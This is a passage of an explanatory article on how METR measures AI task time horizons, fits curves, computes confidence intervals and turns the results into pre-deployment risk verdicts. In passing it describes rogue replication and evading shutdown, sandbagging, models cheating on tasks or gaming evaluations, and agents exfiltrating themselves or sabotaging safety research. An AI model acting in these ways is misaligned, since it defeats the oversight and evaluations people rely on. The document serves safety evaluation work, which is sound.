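# How METR uses task time horizons to judge the risk of releasing AI models

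## What METR judges, and why it turned to task length

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models and judges how close they are to being able to cause a catastrophe. Part of its work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic gives METR access to a model before its public release. METR runs the model on a set of tasks and reports what the results imply about risk. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 through to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in June and September 2026. METR takes no payment for evaluations, although developers give it access and free usage.

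During 2025 METR came to base its judgment largely on one measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. (An agent is a model plus the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and it must work out the conversion rules from example files. Kwa and colleagues put the task at 56 minutes of human work. If a model has a 50% horizon of 56 minutes, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly that length, more often on shorter ones and less often on longer ones. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve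 to the agent's results on well over a hundred tasks.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

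### What the hours refer to

The hours in a time horizon are how long a task takes a human, though people often take them to be how long an AI system can work on its own. METR explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, and it might also be able to run all weekend.

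A model also can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the next step depends on what one has already tried.

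The human in the definition is also skilled but new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, which may be much less than someone who already knows the code would do. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for delegating work. One of the paper's main authors points out in METR (2026) that some tasks are worth automating only when the success rate exceeds 98%, and adds that the measurements are much less precise than readers tend to assume.

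### Why task length

AI progress is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score. A benchmark stops being useful within a few years, as models improve and their scores bunch near the top. Before the horizon paper, anyone comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 had to judge by impression how the benchmarks of the two periods compared. The time humans take to complete tasks provides a single scale for both models. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), with a doubling roughly every seven months in between.

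David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, gave a further reason in *47*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026). Most benchmarks get harder by demanding rarer knowledge, and models already handled that kind of difficulty very well, answering Olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can solve. Yet they often failed at tasks only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to measure what they lacked. Timing only people who already have the relevant expertise mostly removes expertise from the measure, so task length should track something like the number of actions a task requires. Rein thinks this may be closer to agency than ordinary benchmark difficulty is, though he calls the idea speculative and says METR has had trouble pinning down "number of actions" directly.

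The tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When Rein explained this choice to Filan, he began with the dangers that METR worries about most, which depend on these skills. He also gave practical reasons, such as that code is easy to score automatically and that developers already put effort into these areas.

### Two precursors of AI takeover

METR's underlying concern is AI takeover, in which AI systems defeat human civilisation, disempower governments and perhaps kill very large numbers of people. METR acknowledges wide disagreement about how likely this is in the foreseeable future. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for long programming jobs, described the required capabilities as seemingly far off. METR therefore looks for two earlier developments that would make takeover much more plausible. It calls these its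 threat models, meaning accounts of how the harm could come about.

In *AI research automation*, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers without AI help, or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion. In *rogue replication*, AI systems can get and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut them down.

Rein explained to Filan how faster research could be a precursor of takeover. AI progress depends on computing power, data and skilled labour, and if AI systems could supply the labour, progress might become very fast. One company might then gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Its safety arguments might also stop holding without anybody noticing, because staff could be too busy racing ahead to check whether a new system understood its evaluation well enough to game it, or reasoned in ways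 its overseers couldn't read. Rein doesn't treat any of this as settled. Computing power and data might limit progress however much artificial labour there was, and he regards the size of that bottleneck as an open question.

Rogue replication is a more direct danger, since a system that pays for its own computers and evades shutdown has escaped the most basic form of human control. METR says such a system would face adversaries such as law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams, and expects that it would need considerable reliability at much more complex operations than current agents can handle.

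METR thinks the overall risk of takeover is likely to be low if AI systems lack the capabilities for either of these two developments, whatever the systems might be inclined to do. This argument suits an outside evaluator because METR can test a model's capabilities in a couple of weeks, whereas the model's goals are much harder to establish. METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (whether its aims match those its developers intended).

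It also left out misuse by people; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the effects of widespread use in society. Another omission, sabotage by AI agents of the work of the company that runs them, such as its safety research, matters more for the takeover question. METR accepts that such sabotage might contribute to a takeover without either precursor having occurred. It had assessed this kind of sabotage for GPT-5 but dropped it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, apart from possible tampering with the evidence for METR's own evaluation. METR had found it hard to decide which sorts of sabotage to cover, and thought that a convincing answer might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. A finding of "low risk" in these reports therefore covers only two routes to catastrophe, and METR accepts that there may be others.

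### From a side result to the main evidence

In February 2025 the time horizon was still a side result. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that month with a safety document, OpenAI (2025), that included a short section on METR's testing. METR had seven days with an earlier version of the model. It ran what the section calls quick experiments, using agent software tuned for another OpenAI model, o1, and found that the model's performance fell between GPT-4o's and o1's, in line with OpenAI's own benchmark results. The horizon was given only in a figure caption, as around 30 minutes, with details to follow in a later publication. The section included no conclusion about catastrophic risk based on the horizon.

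The section did include a warning that tests on a fully trained model "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances", and that more robust assurances might need tests during development, tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and some allowance for known elicitation gaps (abilities that the testers had failed to draw out of the model).

The horizon paper appeared in March 2025. That month, METR also submitted comments on the US government's planned AI Action Plan, which named factors it wanted policymakers to plan around. It put first the rapid improvement of AI systems at carrying out long tasks independently, followed by the feedback loop of AI systems improving at AI research.

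By August, when METR evaluated GPT-5 before release, it had addressed some of the gaps listed in the GPT-4.5 section. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also found many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Testing during development was still mostly missing. That November, METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 4th and published its report on the 19th.

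METR concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through AI research automation or rogue replication. It considered either precursor very unlikely to arrive without a dramatic break in the trend, or a change in the models' architecture or in the tools and access they had. "Incremental" meant a gain in capability no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognized that, under this definition, a far more capable next model would not have counted as incremental, so the prediction could not have been proved wrong in the very case people worry about. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR switched to calendar time and asked what OpenAI might reach within six months, assuming no exceptional breakthrough or increase in computing power. This made the prediction easier to prove wrong.

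METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. However, METR warns that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

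### The inference in outline

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the most explicit version of the reasoning. METR groups it under three headings (evaluate the model, extrapolate the trend, connect the result to the threat models), but the first covers several separate steps. Dividing the reasoning into five steps makes it easier to see where it could go wrong.

1. **Measure the horizon.** METR has the agent attempt 170 tasks and reads the 50% time horizon off the fitted curve. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this came to 2 hours 42 minutes, a modest advance on GPT-5 and in line with the trend.
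2. **State the uncertainty.** The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
3. **Check for underestimation.** METR looks for reasons why the model might be much better than its score: faulty tasks, too harsh a treatment of cheating, unsuitable agent software, or deliberate underperformance. Some of these checks depend on statements by OpenAI that METR did not verify.
4. **Project forward.** METR takes the growth of the horizon over past years, makes pessimistic assumptions, and works out how high the horizon might be six months later. It settled on an upper bound of 20 hours.
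5. **Compare with the threat.** METR asks whether agents at the projected level could bring about AI research automation or rogue replication. It judged both unlikely.

Mistakes early in this sequence carry through to the end. The projection multiplies the measured horizon by a growth factor, so if the measurement were half the true value, the projection would be half what it should be. To compare the projection with the threat, METR has to rely on its experience of how earlier agents performed in real use, because no formula converts hours of software work into a chance of rogue replication. The argument also assumes that the trend holds, and METR says it cannot rule out a significant break.

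### Why the verdict covers models that do not exist yet

METR ended an evaluation of one model with a claim about its successors because a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. METR had made this argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before release works well for cars and toys, whose danger falls mainly on the customer and starts with the sale. But before an AI model is released, thieves could steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and run it themselves. Employees could misuse it in secret. An agent with unintended goals could interfere with research or copy itself out of the company's computers during internal use, or even during training.

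An evaluation finished just before release comes too late for all of these, because the developer has already had the model for some time and may be far along in developing the next one. METR still thought pre-deployment tests would probably be necessary, but it asked developers to test earlier, at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast what their future models could do.

METR usually cannot test earlier unless a developer lets it, but it can forecast from the steady trend in its own data. A single score shows only what a model can do now. With several years of time horizons on one scale, METR can put a rough upper limit on what the same developer might be running internally some months later, including models that no outsider has seen. Such a conclusion goes out of date, so METR's finding on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered only about six months from November 2025, and the same reassurance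 after that required a new measurement.

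## How a horizon is measured: tasks, human times and the fitted curve

The time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that METR reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depends on which tasks METR chose, which people it timed and how it fitted the curve. Some of these choices change the result by more than the 18% difference between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.

### The three task sets

TH1, the first version of the suite, had 170 tasks from three collections. Nearly all of the 97 longer and more varied tasks came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a larger METR collection. According to *Think Fast* (2026), a paper on how models perform without written reasoning, the full HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes.

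The 97 tasks take a person from one minute to 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Each task comes with instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, by accident or on purpose.

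RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, all rated at eight hours. In one, the agent gets a small language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside it) have been shuffled, and has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can. Attempts are scored on a scale because there is no single right answer.

The other 66 tasks are Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote these tasks because GPT-3 had scored zero on everything longer, and they finished them before testing any model on them, so that the results couldn't influence which tasks they chose. Recent models get almost all of them right. SWAA is mainly useful for extending the trend back to 2019. GPT-2 couldn't hold enough text to run as an agent,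 so they entered zeros for it on HCAST and RE-Bench.

SWAA tasks take people seconds, and HCAST has few tasks that take them less than about four minutes. A horizon of a minute or two is therefore hard to measure well.

### How long a task takes a person

To set the length of an HCAST task, METR timed paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they did it in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people means multiplying their times and taking the square root. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task's length is 60 minutes, while an ordinary average would be 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times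 tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicted the models' success better.

In TH1, 21 tasks had no successful timed attempt, so a researcher estimated their lengths, for example from looser test runs or from similar tasks. In the RE-Bench collection, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the task length at eight hours and used the average human score as the pass mark. For the SWAA collection, METR's staff answered the questions on a custom web page that stopped the timer when they chose an answer.

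These lengths are rough. In a March 2026 post on its modelling choices, METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is about four. If METR rates a task at two hours based on one attempt, its true length could be 40 minutes or six hours.

There are also biases, and they don't all point the same way. People made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. METR leaves the failed attempts out of the human times, partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up early because they could earn more by moving on to another task. But some failures presumably happened because the task was hard. Leaving those out makes the task look shorter than it is, and so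 makes the models' horizons too low. Kwa and colleagues expect this problem to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the people doing the tasks, using the same method as for the models. It was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues attribute this largely to the pay scheme and warn against comparing the human horizon directly with the models' horizons.

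The people's lack of background knowledge has the opposite effect, because it makes them take longer. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. The effect was larger on a handful of real repairs to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code, and one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

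So few repairs can't establish that this ratio holds in general. If it did, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes would correspond to 9 to 32 minutes of work by someone who knew the code. That matters for judging risk because the researchers an AI system would have to replace at an AI company know their own code.

### Running the agent

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes one command, sees the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer or runs out of its allowance. Kwa and colleagues used a more elaborate scaffold for o1, which had trouble using tools. At each step, o1 drafted a plan and proposed six commands, three that followed the plan and three that ignored it. It then graded each command twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average grade.

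A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak, so METR tries out scaffolds before the main test. It does this on a separate "dev set" of tasks, because tuning the scaffold on the test tasks would inflate the score. On its page of current measurements, METR lists developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex, among the scaffold options.

The agent then attempts every task in the main set several times from scratch. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts per task, and METR's page now lists six. Each attempt has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, partly because OpenAI's interface couldn't return several candidate replies to one request, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. Allowing more than 5 million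 tokens helped only modestly, which suggests that the limit wasn't holding the model back much.

METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is the score that people had to reach, or on RE-Bench the average score they reached. METR also changes passes to fails where the agent cheated. When Kwa and colleagues kept the graded scores instead of converting them to passes and fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly two hours, about twice its usual value. They thought this overstated recent models' abilities, since averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

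### The fitted curve

METR now has a length *t* in human time for each task, and for each agent a success rate on that task. It assumes that the agent's chance of success, *p*, falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The two unknowns are *h* and β. When a task's length equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off around that point. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

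*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

With β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the agent's odds of success. A larger β gives a sharper boundary between the tasks an agent can do and those it can't. Only the ratio between task lengths matters, so going from 10 to 20 minutes lowers the odds by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours.

METR looks for the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. As METR sets out in the March post, this means maximising a sum over all the tasks:

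Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

*S* is the agent's actual success rate on a task, and *p* is the rate the curve predicts. Each term is highest when the two agree, and drops sharply when the curve predicts near-certain success or failure and the agent does the opposite. The weight *w* is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in the family, which keeps a family with many near-identical tasks from dominating the result. For example, each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that removing the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

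The method resembles item response theory, which testing specialists use to score exams. They usually estimate how hard each question is from who answered it correctly. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so the result is in hours and each model can be fitted separately. To do this, METR has to assume that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

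In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range of task lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The time people spend reading instructions on short tasks may partly explain this flat stretch. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon lies well beyond it, where METR's assumption holds up better.

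### What the slope implies for longer tasks

An agent that succeeds four times out of five has odds of 4 to 1. Setting (*h*/*t*)^β equal to 4 and solving for *t* gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = *h*(1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap depends only on the slope, β. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 162 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. We can use those two numbers to calculate β and then the chance of success on a task of any length. The arithmetic that follows isn't METR's.

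- The ratio of the horizons is 162/30 = 5.4, so 4^(1/β) = 5.4.
- Taking logarithms, β = log 4 / log 5.4, or about 0.82.
- A 20-hour task is 1,200 minutes long. The odds of success are (162/1,200)^0.82, or about 0.19.
- Odds of 0.19 are a probability of 0.19/1.19, or about 16%.

The same curve gives 69% for a one-hour task and 29% for an eight-hour one. So an agent with a horizon of under three hours may still complete some 20-hour tasks. The 16% estimate for those tasks is weak, though. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in TH1 were rated at eight hours or more, so the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve. The published inputs also vary, and a table that METR released in January 2026 gives the model's TH1 horizon as 173 minutes, which would raise the estimate to 18%.

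The 16% is an average over 20-hour tasks, so six tries at one particular 20-hour project won't necessarily make a success likely. The formula accounts only for task length, but much of the variation in success is between tasks of the same length, as GPT-5's results near its horizon showed. Different models also tend to complete the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. The average for tasks of a given length is therefore only a starting point for judging whether an agent could complete a specific dangerous project.

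### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15, and revised the description or the human time of another 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

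METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of those 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, which can easily be off by a factor of four, and these tasks matter most for the strongest models.

METR re-measured 14 models on the new suite. Some of the results, in minutes, were:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
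| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same as before, and METR attributes most of the change in their horizons to the change of tasks and to chance variation between runs. METR had also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but thinks this explains a relatively small share. To check, it ran some models on the old tasks in both systems. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons in both systems.

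Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals. The later GPT-4's new horizon, 3.6 minutes, is slightly below its old lower limit of 4.0. Its old estimate was near the range between SWAA and HCAST, where there were few tasks, which may be one reason it moved so far. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the trend also became somewhat steeper.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and says the revision showed how important it is to define which tasks the suite should represent. Comparing a TH1 horizon with a TH1.1 horizon can therefore mislead. For example, GPT-5 scored 214 minutes on TH1.1, well above the 162 minutes that its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had scored on TH1. The January table has no TH1.1 figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.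 If its horizon had risen as much as GPT-5's, it would be about 250 minutes, which is still within the interval METR published for it in November.

### The regularization error

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Until then, its code had maximised 10 times the sum given above, minus β². Statisticians often add a penalty of this kind, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting extreme values to sparse data. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, which made all the curves too flat, and METR says there was no good reason to want that.

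Flattening the curve pivots it around the region where most of the tasks are. A strong model mostly succeeds there, so its flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, making its horizon too long. A weak model mostly fails there, so the same flattening makes its horizon too short. METR fixed this by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while 80% horizons generally rose.

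The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max above and in the table are from before the correction. Its true slope was therefore probably steeper than 0.82, and its chance of success on a 20-hour task somewhat lower than 16%. For METR's verdict in November 2025, this error was on the cautious side.

The correction didn't remove every oddity of the curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, where the formula predicts almost certain success. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent manages only 90%, the mismatch is penalized so heavily that the best fit is a flatter curve overall. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, by counting all its attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this record was strictly better than the model's real one, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2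 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. METR thinks this is probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the end of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

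## What the confidence intervals cover and leave out

METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The interval covers only the chance variation in which tasks were in the suite and how the model's attempts at them turned out. It doesn't cover errors from fitting a curve of the wrong shape, misjudging how long the tasks take humans, or a developer having trained its model on the tasks METR has made public. Some of these errors could shift the estimate by a third or more, though METR finds that correcting for them generally leaves the estimate inside the interval.

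### How METR calculates an interval

Ideally, METR would write thousands of new task suites of the same kind, run the model on each, and see how much the horizon varied. Since it can't, it uses a bootstrap, a standard statistical method that repeatedly draws samples from the existing data and treats each sample as new data. METR's bootstrap is hierarchical, meaning that it draws at several levels. METR's March 2026 post on its modelling choices gives the order of the draws for TH1.1, which has about 80 task families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

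1. METR draws 80 families at random from the 80, putting each one back before the next draw. Some families come up two or three times, and on average about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Within each family it has drawn, METR draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, it draws from the agent's attempts. If the agent passed four attempts out of eight, the draw might contain three passes, or six.
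4. METR recalculates the family weights, fits the curve to this reshuffled data and records the horizon.
5. It repeats the whole procedure many times (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 rounds) and sorts the results. The middle 95% form the interval, which leaves the lowest 250 and the highest 250 outside it.

METR draws task families first because a model that can do one task in a family can usually do the others. If METR drew tasks individually, 20 near-identical tasks would count as 20 separate pieces of evidence, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

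The interval therefore shows how far the estimate might have moved if METR had built the suite from other tasks of the same kind. Repeating the test on the same tasks changes the estimate much less. When METR ran Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, on the TH1 tasks in two software frameworks, the horizon was 289 minutes in one and 270 in the other, although each interval ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. METR points out that the bootstrap overstates the variation between runs because the runs use the same tasks.

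The move from TH1 to TH1.1 is also a weaker test of the intervals than it appears. Most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals, but METR had kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some in revised form. Intervals that allow for an entirely new set of tasks should easily contain the shifts caused by a much smaller change. METR makes this point about the growth trend, and it applies equally to individual models' horizons.

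The bootstrap also assumes that METR's tasks are a random sample from some wider population, an assumption METR can't fully meet. METR picked the tasks by judgment, and one of the horizon paper's main authors concedes in a METR post that the population is "not super well-defined". Resampling the same tasks can't produce one that is longer than 30 hours, or of a kind that nobody at METR thought to write.

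### Why the upper end stretches for strong models

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval extending a factor of 2.2 in each direction. METR says a factor of about two each way has been normal, but the interval for Opus 4.5 was lopsided. Its horizon on TH1 was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes (over 21 hours), so the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate.

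The confidence intervals were more lopsided for longer horizons. The ratios below are based on the figures METR published in January 2026, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is slightly higher than in the November report.

| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1 interval | Upper end ÷ horizon, TH1 | Upper end ÷ horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28–94 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 | 48–165 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
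| GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 81–411 | 2.4 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110–1,268 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Kwa and colleagues explain that to measure a horizon well, METR needs many tasks of about that length that the model passes about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour, and TH1 had plenty of tasks on either side of that. Opus 4.5's was nearly five hours, and only 14 tasks took a person eight hours or more. Some bootstrap samples happen to leave out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.5 failed, so the fitted curve falls too slowly to reach 50% until 20 hours or beyond. The lower end of the interval varies less because the suite has many shorter tasks and a strong model passes most of them in any sample.

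On TH1.1, which has more than twice as many long tasks as TH1, Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate rose by half an hour, and the upper end fell by about nine hours, to 2.3 times the estimate. The model hadn't changed, so most of the extra width on TH1 came from the shortage of long tasks.

The narrower interval understates the uncertainty a little, though, because METR's bootstrap treats every task's length as exact. METR only estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks, and the interval doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

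Adding longer tasks also only postpones the problem. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page of measurements in May 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

### Comparing two models

The intervals for GPT-5 (68 to 281 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (75 to 350) overlap almost completely. Most of the error is common to both, so the overlap doesn't mean that METR couldn't tell the models apart. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for models. If a suite happens to contain many of the easier ones, every model's horizon comes out too long.

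Suppose a task suite inflates two models' horizons by 50%, raising one from 2 hours to 3 and its successor's from 2.5 hours to 3.75. The successor still comes out 25% ahead, because the shared error cancels in the comparison. METR runs the bootstrap for each model separately, so the published intervals include all of the shared error, and readers can't tell from them how much would cancel when comparing models.

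The cancelling also explains why Kwa and colleagues trusted their growth trend more than any single horizon. Their 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, about 19% either side of the estimate, even though the individual horizons were uncertain by a factor of about two.

METR describes the error on comparisons between models as "a bit smaller" than the error on individual estimates, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 18% longer than GPT-5's. That result is good evidence against a large jump in capability, but it can't show how big a small jump was.

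In its November 2025 report, METR compared models both with each other and with a fixed threshold. It argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental step from GPT-5 by comparing the two models, so much of the error cancelled. It also argued that no model on this trend would be dangerous within six months, which required comparing a time horizon with a fixed level of 20 hours. The error doesn't cancel in that comparison. If the tasks are too hard for their length ratings, every model looks further from 20 hours than it is.

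### Failures on easy tasks, and other curves

As models approach the limit of the longest tasks in the suite, the choice of curve has more effect on their estimated time horizons. In its March post, METR examines this effect mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured by then. Estimates for other models generally change less.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve because the formula METR uses to fit it contains logarithms. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on a task and the agent manages 90%. The sum that METR maximises is then 0.37 lower than it would be with a perfect prediction. If the curve predicts 50% and the agent manages 60%, the error is again about ten percentage points, but the sum is only 0.02 lower. The error on the very easy task therefore counts about 18 times as much as the similar-sized error in the middle of the curve.

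When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at short tasks as successes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Rough calculations from the published horizons give Opus 4.6 about a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite, under the original curve and about 25% under the altered one. A few failures on tasks that take a person minutes therefore considerably raise the model's estimated success rate on tasks that take most of a working week.

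METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some chance of failure. The number was loosely inspired by research on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. Another keeps METR's curve but minimises squared errors, which makes the two ten-point misses in the example above count almost equally. Some methods assume no formula. One of these takes a rolling average of the success rate over tasks within a factor of two in length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

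METR tested several methods by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. METR's own type of curve predicted best when all models shared a single slope. Several other methods did about as well as the standard version, which estimates a separate slope for each model. Estimating separate slopes apparently adds more noise than information. Percentages in the March post imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours on the standard curve, and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes, up from about 1 hour 10 minutes.

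The standard curve also links the two horizons, because it has only two adjustable parameters and METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. According to METR, a model that improves on tasks it passes a fifth of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, even if it is as reliable as before on easier tasks. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

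### Errors in the task lengths

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans can be off by a factor of three or four. In the middle of the range, these errors largely average out over the 228 tasks.

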